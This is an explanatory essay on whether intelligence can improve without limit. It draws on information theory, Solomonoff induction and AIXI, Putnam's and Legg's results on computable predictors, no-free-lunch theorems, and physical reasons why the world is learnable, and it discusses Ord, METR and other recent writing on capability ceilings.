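# Is intelligence indefinitely scalable? Limits to learning and prediction

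## What would it mean for intelligence to improve without limit?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly treats intelligence as the ability to learn from experience and use what is learned to make good predictions and choices. Computers have become much better at this over the past decade, which gives some practical importance to the old question of whether learning and prediction can keep improving indefinitely, or whether the world sets a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove. Such a limit would apply even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power, unlike limits caused by a shortage of money, chips or electricity.

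Whether the limit exists depends on how much regularity the world contains, how much of that regularity a learner can find with feasible resources, and how much of the rest is chance. Information theory, the mathematics of data and uncertainty, has exact terms for these, most of which can be introduced with a biased coin.

### Prediction and its floor

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and each toss is independent of the others. Before every toss a predictor states a probability for heads and a probability for tails. Learning means adjusting those probabilities in the light of earlier tosses so that later predictions improve. The usual way to grade the predictions is log loss: the penalty on a toss is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the predictor gave to the side that came up. A stated probability of one half costs 1 bit, one quarter costs 2 bits, and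 a correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing. The average penalty is the predictor's average surprise per toss, and lower is better. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

A newcomer to the coin who states 50% pays 1 bit per toss. After some tosses the newcomer might move to 70%, and the average falls to 0.64 bits. At 90% it is 0.47 bits. Further confidence does harm: a predictor that states 99% pays 0.68 bits on average, because one toss in ten lands tails and each of those costs 6.6 bits. In general, if heads has the true probability p and the predictor states q, the average loss is

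−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q)

and it reaches its minimum where q equals p. The value at that minimum, 0.47 bits here, is the coin's entropy. A predictor that has the bias exactly right has nothing more to learn from the tosses, and it goes on paying 0.47 bits for every one of them. Neither a larger computer nor a thousand more years of tossing would lower the figure.

Excess loss is the difference between a predictor's loss and the lowest loss possible with the same inputs. It is 0.53 bits for the newcomer, 0.17 bits for a predictor that states 70%, and zero for one that states 90%. Learning can remove all of it. The remaining loss, here 0.47 bits, is irreducible error, which no predictor with the same inputs could remove. A predictor with a new input, such as high-speed camera footage of the coin leaving the thumb, might get well below 0.47 bits. A claim that a task has a high irreducible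 error is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

Unlike the coin flips, most things people want to predict depend on what came before. Take a climate in which wet and dry days are equally common and each day has a 90% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. A predictor that ignores past weather can do no better than 50% accuracy and an average log loss of 1 bit per day, while one that uses yesterday's weather can reduce the loss to 0.47 bits. The entropy rate of a process is the lowest average log loss per new symbol that any predictor could reach, given the whole past. Yesterday's weather is enough to reach it in this climate, but predicting the next word of a novel may depend on a remark made two hundred pages earlier.

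Prediction is also closely tied to compression. A record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin takes about 1,000 bits, and no general coding method can shorten it on average. A record of 1,000 tosses of the biased coin takes only about 470 bits, because a code can give the shortest labels to the most likely sequences. Data can be compressed only if they contain some regularity that allows a shorter description. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, applies this idea to language models. Developers train these models to minimise log loss over vast amounts of text, and the report treats this training as an approximation to universal compression within limited resources.

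### Three claims in one question

The idea that intelligence could improve without limit combines three claims: that some score can rise forever, that the world always has more structure to learn, and that learning more is always useful. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as the coin example shows.

A learner that estimates the coin's bias from a large number of tosses, n, has an excess loss of roughly 0.72/n bits per toss. That is 0.0007 bits after a thousand tosses and 0.0000007 after a million. If the learner's score is one divided by its excess loss, the score rises from about 1,400 to about 1.4 million, and it keeps rising as long as the tosses continue. Yet the only thing left to learn is more decimal places of the coin's bias. The learner's total loss falls only from 0.4697 to 0.4690 bits per toss, too small a gain for a gambler to justify collecting the extra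 data.

Having infinitely many regularities to discover does not guarantee unlimited improvement either. If the first discovery lowers a predictor's loss by 0.1 bits and each later one lowers it by half as much as the one before, all of them together lower it by only 0.2 bits. If each discovery also takes more effort than the last, learning stops being worthwhile after a handful of them.

### How the scale changes the answer

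Whether an intelligence score can rise forever depends partly on how the score is defined. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes two obstacles to putting a number on intelligence. First, researchers disagree about what to measure. Some look at performance over many tasks (the Legg-Hutter score averages it over all computable tasks), while others look at how efficiently a system acquires new abilities. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine how much more intelligent one system is than another.

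Chess shows why that second obstacle is serious. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which rest on a simpler quantity. In the Bradley-Terry model every player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of strength, with constants chosen so that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Leaving draws aside, its progress looks like this:

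| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same program playing the same games, but Elo rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the share of games won flattens out below 100%. Ord objects to papers that contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere, when the chess results could be called either linear or exponential.

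Some changes of scale preserve whether growth is unbounded. Ord calls two measures similar when unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other. Elo and strength are similar in this sense, since the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit, only more slowly. The share of games won is similar to neither, because it can't exceed 100% however strong the player becomes.

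Ord's other example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. A system that fails at one task in 100 has a mean of 100 tasks between failures and a reliability of 99%. If it improves to one failure in 10,000, the mean grows a hundredfold while reliability rises to 99.99%. If it then stops failing, the mean becomes infinite and reliability reaches 100%. Over a million tasks, the hundredfold improvement prevents 9,900 failures, while the infinite improvement prevents the remaining 100. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this infinity a coordinate singularity, meaning that it arises from the choice of measure and disappears under another.

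The other scale may measure improvement as accurately as reliability does, depending on how tasks combine. Suppose a job has 10,000 steps, a single error ruins it, and errors occur independently. A system with 99% reliability per step practically never finishes the job. At 99.99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 100% it always finishes. A gain of less than one percentage point can therefore make a useless system useful, so a bounded score near its maximum can still leave a lot to gain.

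The same issue arises with the time horizon, the best-known measure of progress in AI agents. Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They gave AI systems tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimated how long skilled people need for each. They then fitted a curve of success against task length. A system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time. Ord regards this as something like a mean time between failures. He argues that a system with an infinite horizon would do the benchmark's kinds of task with perfect reliability at any length, but might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or creative work. Other systems might also solve much harder problems with less computation. Kwa and colleagues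 likewise write that an infinite horizon "does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI".

An infinite horizon may mean even less than Ord allows. By Kwa and colleagues' definition, a system has an infinite 80% horizon if it succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task that human experts can do, a point also made in the LessWrong forum post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*. Such a system could fail one task in five. But Ord had proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk of failure is constant for every minute of human working time that a task contains. Under that model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and either is infinite only if the system never fails.

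Ord has since given up the model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that agents' failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. If it declined fast enough, the success rate would level off above zero, and the horizon could be infinite even for an imperfect agent. The same paper warns that horizon curves alone cannot establish that the failure rate declines within a task. When a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, the hard ones account for most of the early failures and the easy ones make up most of what remains, so the overall failure rate seems to fall even if it is constant within every task.

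Broken benchmark tasks can also distort horizon estimates. METR (2026) explains that if a few broken tasks capped scores at 98%, the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. A model could then have a 50% horizon of several hours and a 99% horizon of zero.

A record of past growth also cannot show that growth has no limit. Ord gives the textbook equation for growth towards a ceiling, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is capability, k the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the second term hardly matters. At a thousandth of the ceiling, growth is only 0.1% slower than a pure exponential, too small a difference to detect in noisy test results. The same caution applies to scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow.

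### Kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six places where a rise in machine intelligence could stop:

- Limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game whose rules favour the other side, and might face intractable prediction problems in chaotic systems or among other agents.
- Limits of intelligence per unit of resources. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
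- Limits of the hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.
- Limits of the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power compared with some method that nobody has invented.
- Limits of training data. Much information about the world, especially what people never put into words, is missing from the data that developers have or could soon collect.
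- Earlier stalls, which come from weaknesses in the AI system that starts the process.

The question of indefinite scalability is about the limits of intelligence itself. The other five limits determine where a particular technology or civilisation would stop, and better chips, new algorithms or more data could shift several of them. Ord thinks that people discussing an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, often overlook this difference. In his view, they tacitly assume that the loop would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, so they model the outcome as omniscient or perfectly rational. A loop that stalled for lack of data would produce something much weaker.

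In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, name four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns to research, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. They judge that AI research could overcome these frictions, but call the evidence preliminary and mixed. One estimate they give puts the returns to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9. Fully automated research would accelerate for as long as this value stayed above 1. If they are right, machines could overtake human experts within a few years. That would tell us little about how far beyond human experts machines could go, and even the best predictor's average loss on the coin would still be 0.47 bits per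 toss.

### Where the main positions stand

Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together. They reason that digital machines can run faster and hold far more in memory than humans, copy themselves exactly, and share what each copy has learned. They are equally firm that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The limits they list include the speed of light, the minimum energy that computation requires, the finite precision of every measurement, the computational difficulty of some problems, and the existence of mathematical questions that no algorithm can settle. They concede that one can rarely tell from such a list whether a particular feat, such as a cure for ageing, is possible.

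François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI abilities, thinks the ceiling is much closer. In posts from March 2026 that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere. He grants that individual people have not reached the bound and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those through external tools. His argument assumes that intelligence has a bounded scale. Even near the bound, whether further improvement is worthwhile depends on the use, as with reliability over 10,000 steps.

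The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view. In the passage that Smith quotes, they argue that many real-world tasks have a high irreducible error and that trained people already perform close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. On a podcast by EFF, the digital-rights organisation, Narayanan said that doctors are held back by what medical research has so far discovered, and that faster computing would not help them. That limit is a shortage of inputs, which new experiments could relieve, whereas irreducible error would remain however many experiments anyone ran. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the pair's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or are about to be.

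Smith takes the possibility of diminishing returns seriously but doubts that human performance is the best achievable. For decades linguists and computer scientists looked for simple laws of language and found few. Language models then learned to write like people, though no one can state the rules they use. Smith proposes that other fields, from economics to turbulence, may also contain "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or pass on but stable enough for a machine to exploit. This is a conjecture, and his main evidence for it is language. Where such regularities exist, some of the error that experts now consider irreducible is excess loss that a better learner could remove.

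## Is there a best possible learner?

How good a learner can get determines how much of the experts' error it could remove. The predictors of the coin and the weather already had the right kind of model and only needed to fill in a number or two. A best possible learner would have to find whatever regularity the data contain without being given the right kind of model. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a learner in 1964. It comes with a strong guarantee, but no computer can run it, and it is easy to prove that no runnable predictor can have the same guarantee.

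### Every program is a hypothesis

Solomonoff's idea relies on a measure of simplicity now named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A short program can print a string of a million ones, so that string is simple, while a typical record of a million fair coin tosses needs a program about as long as the record itself. The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), but no algorithm can find the exact value for every string.

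Solomonoff's predictor receives a sequence of zeros and ones, one symbol at a time, and states a probability for the next. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the source of the data, and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance that fair coin flips would spell out that program, as *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) explains. The data then eliminate every program whose output disagrees with them. If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, the predicted probability of a 1 after x is

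M(x1) / M(x)

Some programs use extra random input as noise, which lets them represent laws that involve chance. The predictor is therefore also a weighted mixture of all computable probability laws.

A mixture of three hypotheses shows how it works. Suppose "always 1" takes 2 bits to describe, while "alternate 1 and 0" and "fair coin" take 3 bits each, so the starting weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The data are 1, 0, 1, 0. The second symbol rules out "always 1". The alternating rule gives these data a probability of 1 and the fair coin gives them 1/16, so the ratio of their weights is now 16 to 1, and the mixture predicts that the next symbol will be 1 with a probability of 97%. After ten alternating symbols, the ratio is 1,024 to 1 and the probability is 99.95%.

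### The cost of learning one law

Let μ be the law that generates the data and K(μ) the length of its shortest program. Since the mixture contains μ with a weight of 2^−K(μ), it gives any record at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. Total log loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so over any sequence, however long, the mixture's loss is at most K(μ) bits more than that of a predictor that knew μ from the start. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) gives the general form, in which having to learn a law with starting weight w adds at most −log₂ w bits to the total loss.

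A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts this into a limit on the errors in the stated probabilities. If each error is the difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 1, then

sum of expected squared errors ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

The sum on the left runs over an infinite future, but the right-hand side is finite for any computable law. For a law of 1,000 bits it is about 347, so the predictor could be wrong by 10 percentage points or more on at most about 34,700 occasions on average, and by 50 points or more on at most about 1,390. Its excess log loss, averaged over a billion symbols, is at most a millionth of a bit per symbol.

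The learner that estimated the coin's bias never stops refining its estimate. Its excess loss is only 0.72/n bits per toss, but the total grows without limit, reaching about 10 bits after a million tosses. This happens because the learner spreads its starting weight over every possible bias, so no single value, including exactly 90%, gets any. Solomonoff's predictor does give weight to exactly 90%, because a short program can specify "nine tenths", so its total excess loss stays below a fixed limit. If the bias were instead a number whose decimals followed no computable rule, no finite program would describe the coin, and Solomonoff's predictor would also keep refining its estimate forever.

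The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Hutter (2009) points out in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that the predictor can still predict poorly very late in a sequence, at positions that are easy to describe. For example, after exactly a million ones, "a million ones, then zeros" is a short program that fits every symbol so far. The predictor therefore gives a higher probability to a 0 coming next than it does after 837,261 ones.

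The predictor also cannot learn every law quickly. Its starting weights add up to at most 1, so no more than about a million laws can take 20 bits or less to learn, and making one law easier to learn makes others harder (the no-free-lunch theorems generalise this trade-off). Sterkenburg argues that any starting weights make the predictor reliable in the long run if every law gets some weight, and that the preference for short programs only determines which laws it learns quickly.

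### From prediction to action

Hutter extended the scheme to agents that act, and called the result AIXI. In each cycle the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI uses a version of Solomonoff's mixture to assign a probability to each sequence of future observations and rewards under each plan, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because an experiment that is likely to raise later rewards already has a high expected value. Once there is nothing useful left to learn about the environment, AIXI stops experimenting.

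AIXI also gives the Legg-Hutter score its upper limit. Shane Legg and Hutter define the score of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V is the total reward that π can expect in μ. The definition caps V at 1, and the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. AIXI has the highest score by construction. Genewein and colleagues, a group that includes both Hutter and Legg, stress that this concerns the average only. In a particular environment, or on a narrow benchmark, a specialised program can do better.

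A single mistake can also do more lasting harm in acting than in predicting. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, with steady rewards behind one and nothing behind the other. However intelligent the agent is, it cannot know in advance which door is right, and if it chooses wrong, it loses all the later rewards. Limited total error in prediction therefore does not guarantee limited losses in action. Hutter concedes that AIXI still lacks a convincing notion of optimality that is strong enough to be meaningful but weak enough for an agent to satisfy.

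AIXI is incomputable, like the predictor inside it. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, does at least as well as any agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per cycle, but it needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle. To compete with programs of 1,000 bits (125 bytes), it would need about 10^301 times as many steps as they do.

### What a bounded score implies

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that performance gains must tend to zero across a series of ever larger AI systems, each of which can do everything its predecessor could. Performance here is the probability that a system solves a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution. This probability never falls and never exceeds 1, so the gains can add up to at most 1.

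This is a textbook property of bounded rising sequences, and the proof uses nothing specific to AI. The theorem doesn't set a ceiling below 1 or a date by which gains must become small. Forty consecutive generations could each gain a full percentage point. Even when gains on this score shrink, the mean time between failures can keep growing. The theorem requires the mix of tasks to stay fixed, but people tend to give more capable systems harder work. Majumdar leaves changing task distributions to future research.

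Majumdar also gives a bound for prediction, but it doesn't limit how fast actual errors can fall. If a predictor uses only hypotheses of up to n bits, allowing one more bit changes its expected loss by at most twice the prior weight of all the longer hypotheses. But the paper calculates each predictor's expected loss from its own probabilities, not the world's, so a predictor that was certain of everything and always wrong would get a perfect result.

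The other half of the paper applies J. Barkley Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It says that any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that can be listed mechanically, has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. Every system in the series that reasons within such a theory therefore leaves some logical task unsolved. The next system may settle that sentence but leave another undecided. Majumdar does not show that these sentences make up a noticeable share of the tasks, so a score could still get arbitrarily close to 1.

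### Why no machine is the best learner

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a more damaging argument in 1963. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam argued that such a rule should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. He then proved that no rule can do both.

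Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build an infinite sequence one symbol at a time, starting from an empty record. At each step, we run the predictor on the record so far and add whichever symbol it gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. This sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and apply the same rule. Yet the predictor never gives more than 50% to the symbol that comes next, so its loss is at least 1 bit per symbol, no better than always assigning 50%.

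Laplace's rule, a classic way to estimate a coin's bias, shows how ordinary such a sequence can be. After n symbols, k of them ones, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next symbol is a 1. This probability starts at 1/2, a tie, so the first symbol is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second symbol is 1. That brings it back to 1/2, so the third symbol is 0, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, but it never learns to predict this alternation, which a child would spot.

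Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence that another computable predictor gets right. The second predictor can predict that sequence perfectly by running the program that constructs it.

One can repair the first predictor by mixing it with the second in equal parts. By the bound for mixtures, the mixture's total loss is at most 1 bit higher than the first predictor's on any sequence, and on the bad sequence it is lower by an amount that grows without limit. But the mixture is also computable, so it has its own bad sequence and can be repaired in the same way. These improvements never end, so no computable predictor is the best. If the score is bounded, however, the gains from the repairs must shrink, because each repair adds a sequence with only limited weight.

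More computing time does not help either. The LessWrong post *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* applies the same kind of argument to predictors with a time limit, and concludes that in general no such predictor can match all the others with the same limit.

Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because it is incomputable. The mathematician Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970, which at first seems to satisfy both requirements. A computer can approximate M(x) by running all programs in turn, each for longer and longer, and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with x. The estimate never falls, and it approaches the true value. M therefore belongs to the class of quantities that a computer can approximate from below, and it matches everything else in that class up to a constant factor.

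But a prediction is the ratio of two such quantities. The estimates of both are still rising, so the estimated ratio can go up or down, and nobody can tell how close it is to the true value. Sterkenburg shows that no computer can approximate the predictions from below. If one could, a program could add 1s to a sequence until the estimated probability of another 1 passed 50%, then add a 0, and repeat. The sequence would be computable, but the predictor would predict it wrongly again and again, contrary to its guarantee. Weaker notions of computability don't solve the problem, because one of the two arguments applies at each level.

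### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out what it would take to learn every simple computable sequence, a weaker goal than learning every computable sequence. He gave the predictors unlimited data, time and memory, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes on it.

Complex data do not always require a complex predictor. A program that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. But a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more. Legg's proof builds on Putnam's construction. The sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor, since the program that generates it needs only the predictor's code and an instruction to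 output the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor had a complexity well below n bits, that sequence would too, so it would be one of those the predictor was supposed to learn.

Predictors of roughly that size exist. Legg's example stores a number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits produce output forever. For each prediction, it runs all these programs in parallel, waits until h of them have produced enough symbols, and takes the next symbol from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Without h, it could not tell a very slow program from one that will never produce more output. Storing h takes about n bits, and the predictor cannot learn h from the sequence.

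A modern language model has billions of parameters, so its size alone meets Legg's requirement for quite large n, but the right bits are hard to find. Legg also proved that for any consistent formal system, once n passes some limit, probably around 1,000 bits, the system cannot prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs, find such a predictor and print it, but the predictor is too complex for any short program to print. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

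These results depend on sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor will learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol within 2^n steps, once n is large enough. For the 400th symbol, this limit is more than 10^120 steps, and it is hard to think of a physical process that would exceed it. Real-world data may therefore not require a complex predictor, but it would still require computing time. Legg's short predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which takes about 6 × 10^60 steps for the 100th symbol. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, likewise see no hope for a learner that is both practical to run and able to learn any computable data.

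### Objections to the ideal

Critics question the usefulness of an incomputable ideal. Hutter calls AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at, and Genewein and colleagues think language model training could in principle approach the universal predictor. Sterkenburg finds talk of approximating the ideal nearly meaningless, because for any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make the method count as an approximation. Every approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive.

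Solomonoff's ideal predictor is more useful as an upper limit. It is a mixture of all computable predictors, so a predictor with a 1,000-bit program can beat it by at most about 1,000 bits in total on any sequence. A machine that beats it by more must have a longer program, with the extra advantage built into its code.

The "about" is needed because K(x) depends on the choice of universal machine. Any such machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter of fixed length, so the choice changes K(x) by at most a constant. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the difference is negligible over a billion symbols but can determine the result over a hundred. For a single string, the choice of machine can make the difference arbitrarily large. A universal machine could, for example, print the complete works of Shakespeare in response to a one-bit program. Hutter regards the search for a "natural"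 machine as the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. Sterkenburg thinks any argument for a preferred machine would be an argument for a particular inductive bias, the set of assumptions by which a learner prefers some explanations of the data to others. If so, even the ideal learner has to start from assumptions it cannot justify.

AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, or a second AIXI as its opponent. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of those environments contains it. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues addressed both problems in 2025 with a class of environments that can contain other universal agents. The extended theory is no closer to running on a computer.

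Finally, an average over all computable worlds may matter little to people, who live in only one world. Genewein and colleagues accept this but reply that narrowing the set requires further assumptions about which worlds to include. Milder remedies are to choose a universal machine on which the relevant worlds have short programs, or to train a predictor on as much data from those worlds as possible. The average also leaves out worlds that no computer could simulate, and it is hard to test whether ours is one of them.

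Putnam's sequences can arise in contests, although they face the same complaint that they seem too contrived to occur in nature. A penalty taker with a perfect copy of the goalkeeper's decision rule could always shoot to the side to which the rule assigns the lower probability, and the goalkeeper would then face the sequence that Putnam constructed. By diving left or right at random, the goalkeeper would guess wrong only half the time, and no computable rule would do better against that opponent.

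## Why can anything be learned about the world at all?

Unlike Solomonoff's ideal predictor, real learners have limited data and computing power, and several mathematical results suggest that they should usually fail. They often succeed, which is evidence about the world as well as about the learners.

### Results that make learning look impossible

David Wolpert proved the best-known of these results, a no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tasted five of the eight kinds and has to predict the other three. Those three could turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, all consistent with the five tastings. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets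 all three right in one of the eight cases, two right in three, one right in three, and none right in one. It averages 1.5 correct predictions out of three, which is no better than guessing.

The same holds for any number of inputs. Averaged over all possible labelings, every learner is right on half of the examples it has not seen, even if its method is perverse. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, holds back some of the data, tests each method on it, and keeps the method that does best. Anti-cross-validation runs the same tests but keeps the method that does worst. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, over all possible problems, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it.

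Almost all possible data lack any regularity to learn. Each program can print only one string, and there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than those strings. So fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, whatever their length.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) connects the two ideas in its title. A program that predicts labels better than chance can also compress them, and random labels are almost never compressible. Given a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier with a 10,000-bit program almost certainly can't get its average log loss much below 0.99 bits, while guessing gives a loss of 1 bit. The classifier can achieve that 0.01-bit reduction only by storing some of the labels in its code.

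Even if similar inputs always have similar outputs, which rules out random labels, learning can be impractical when there are many input variables. Take a function whose variables each range from 0 to 1 and whose output never changes faster than its inputs do. To predict the output to within about 0.1, a learner needs an example near every point, which takes roughly ten positions along each variable. That makes 100 examples for two variables and 10^20 for twenty. At a million examples per second, collecting 10^20 would take over three million years.

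*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) considers greyscale images of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each of the 256^1,000,000 possible images, which is far more than the number of atoms in the universe (about 10^78). Yet neural networks, programs built from many simple units with adjustable connections, can tell cats from dogs with thousands or millions of parameters. The images and rules that people care about must therefore be a tiny, unusual minority of the possible ones, even if people tend to study what they can learn.

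### Symmetry, locality and low order

Lin and colleagues trace much of this good fortune to physics. One of their examples is a microphone that records the air pressure at n moments. To describe which recordings are likely, they write its surprise, in the sense of log loss, as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies a few of the readings together. If a term could involve any number of readings, the list of terms would never end. Three common features of physical laws shorten it. For 1,000 readings, the number of parameters falls as follows:

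| Assumption added | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Each term involves at most two readings (low order) | 501,501 |
| Only neighbouring readings interact (locality) | about 2,000 |
| The same rule applies at every moment (symmetry) | 3 |

A short recording may be enough to learn from when there are three unknown numbers instead of half a million. Fundamental physics has all three features. The standard model of particle physics needs no terms that multiply more than four variables, and Lin and colleagues count 32 parameters in it.

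Complicated data can come from a chain of simple steps. About ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine the statistics of density variations in the early universe. Those variations shaped the faint radiation that still fills the sky. The Planck satellite recorded this radiation, with added noise, in about a trillion measurements. Astronomers can reverse these steps one at a time to recover the ten numbers.

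These arguments do not guarantee simplicity everywhere. Lin and colleagues warn that if some variables in a simple system go unrecorded, the statistics of the rest generally become complicated. The same happens if instruments record scrambled combinations of the variables. An economist who sees prices but not the intentions behind them may therefore face complicated statistics even if the underlying laws are simple.

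### Functions built from small parts

Some kinds of structure directly reduce the number of examples needed to learn from data with many inputs. The data may vary in far fewer directions than they have inputs, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) treats finding these directions as the common task behind almost all modern machine learning. If twenty inputs vary along only two directions, a hundred examples may again be enough.

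A function can also depend on all twenty inputs but combine them a few at a time. Poggio (2026), in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, calls this sparse compositionality. Suppose a function combines its twenty inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. It then consists of 19 functions of two variables each. If each took about 100 examples to learn, the whole function would take about 1,900 instead of 10^20. The true number is higher because errors accumulate from stage to stage and the learner usually sees only the final output, but it need not grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

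Networks with many layers suit such functions. Lin and colleagues show that four units are enough to multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy, so a deep network can multiply twenty numbers in stages with roughly 80 units. They also prove that a network with a single layer between input and output needs at least 2^20 units, about a million, to do the same.

Poggio makes the stronger claim that sparse compositionality follows from efficient computability. A computer works through elementary operations on a few bits each, so any function it can compute in a reasonable number of steps breaks down into small parts. If nature's processes are efficiently computable, they have this structure. But ciphers have it too, since they are quick to compute, and cryptographers design them to look random. The structure alone therefore can't make a function learnable. Poggio adds a second condition, which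 he calls genericity, that the structure must leave traces in simple statistics of the data. These traces can guide a learner that improves by small corrections. His book is a draft, written with the help of two AI systems, and he warns that it contains errors.

### Coarse variables with their own laws

A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and nobody could measure or calculate all their paths. Yet squeezing the air into half the space at the same temperature doubles its pressure. The law relating pressure, volume and temperature doesn't require tracking individual molecules. Replacing a detailed description with a few such summary variables is called coarse-graining. It helps prediction when the future values of the summary variables depend almost entirely on their present values.

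*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026), a speculative paper, argues that the world is intelligible only because it allows coarse-graining, which means treating situations as the same when they differ only in detail. Learning from experience requires situations to recur, and in full detail they practically never do. Suppose a camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels took 30 random pictures a second for 80 years. By Li's formula, the chance that any picture would appear twice is about two in a billion. If the camera recorded only the number of white pixels, the common values would recur within seconds. Li also derives language and logic from the energy that computation requires, but this derivation needs much more doubtful assumptions.

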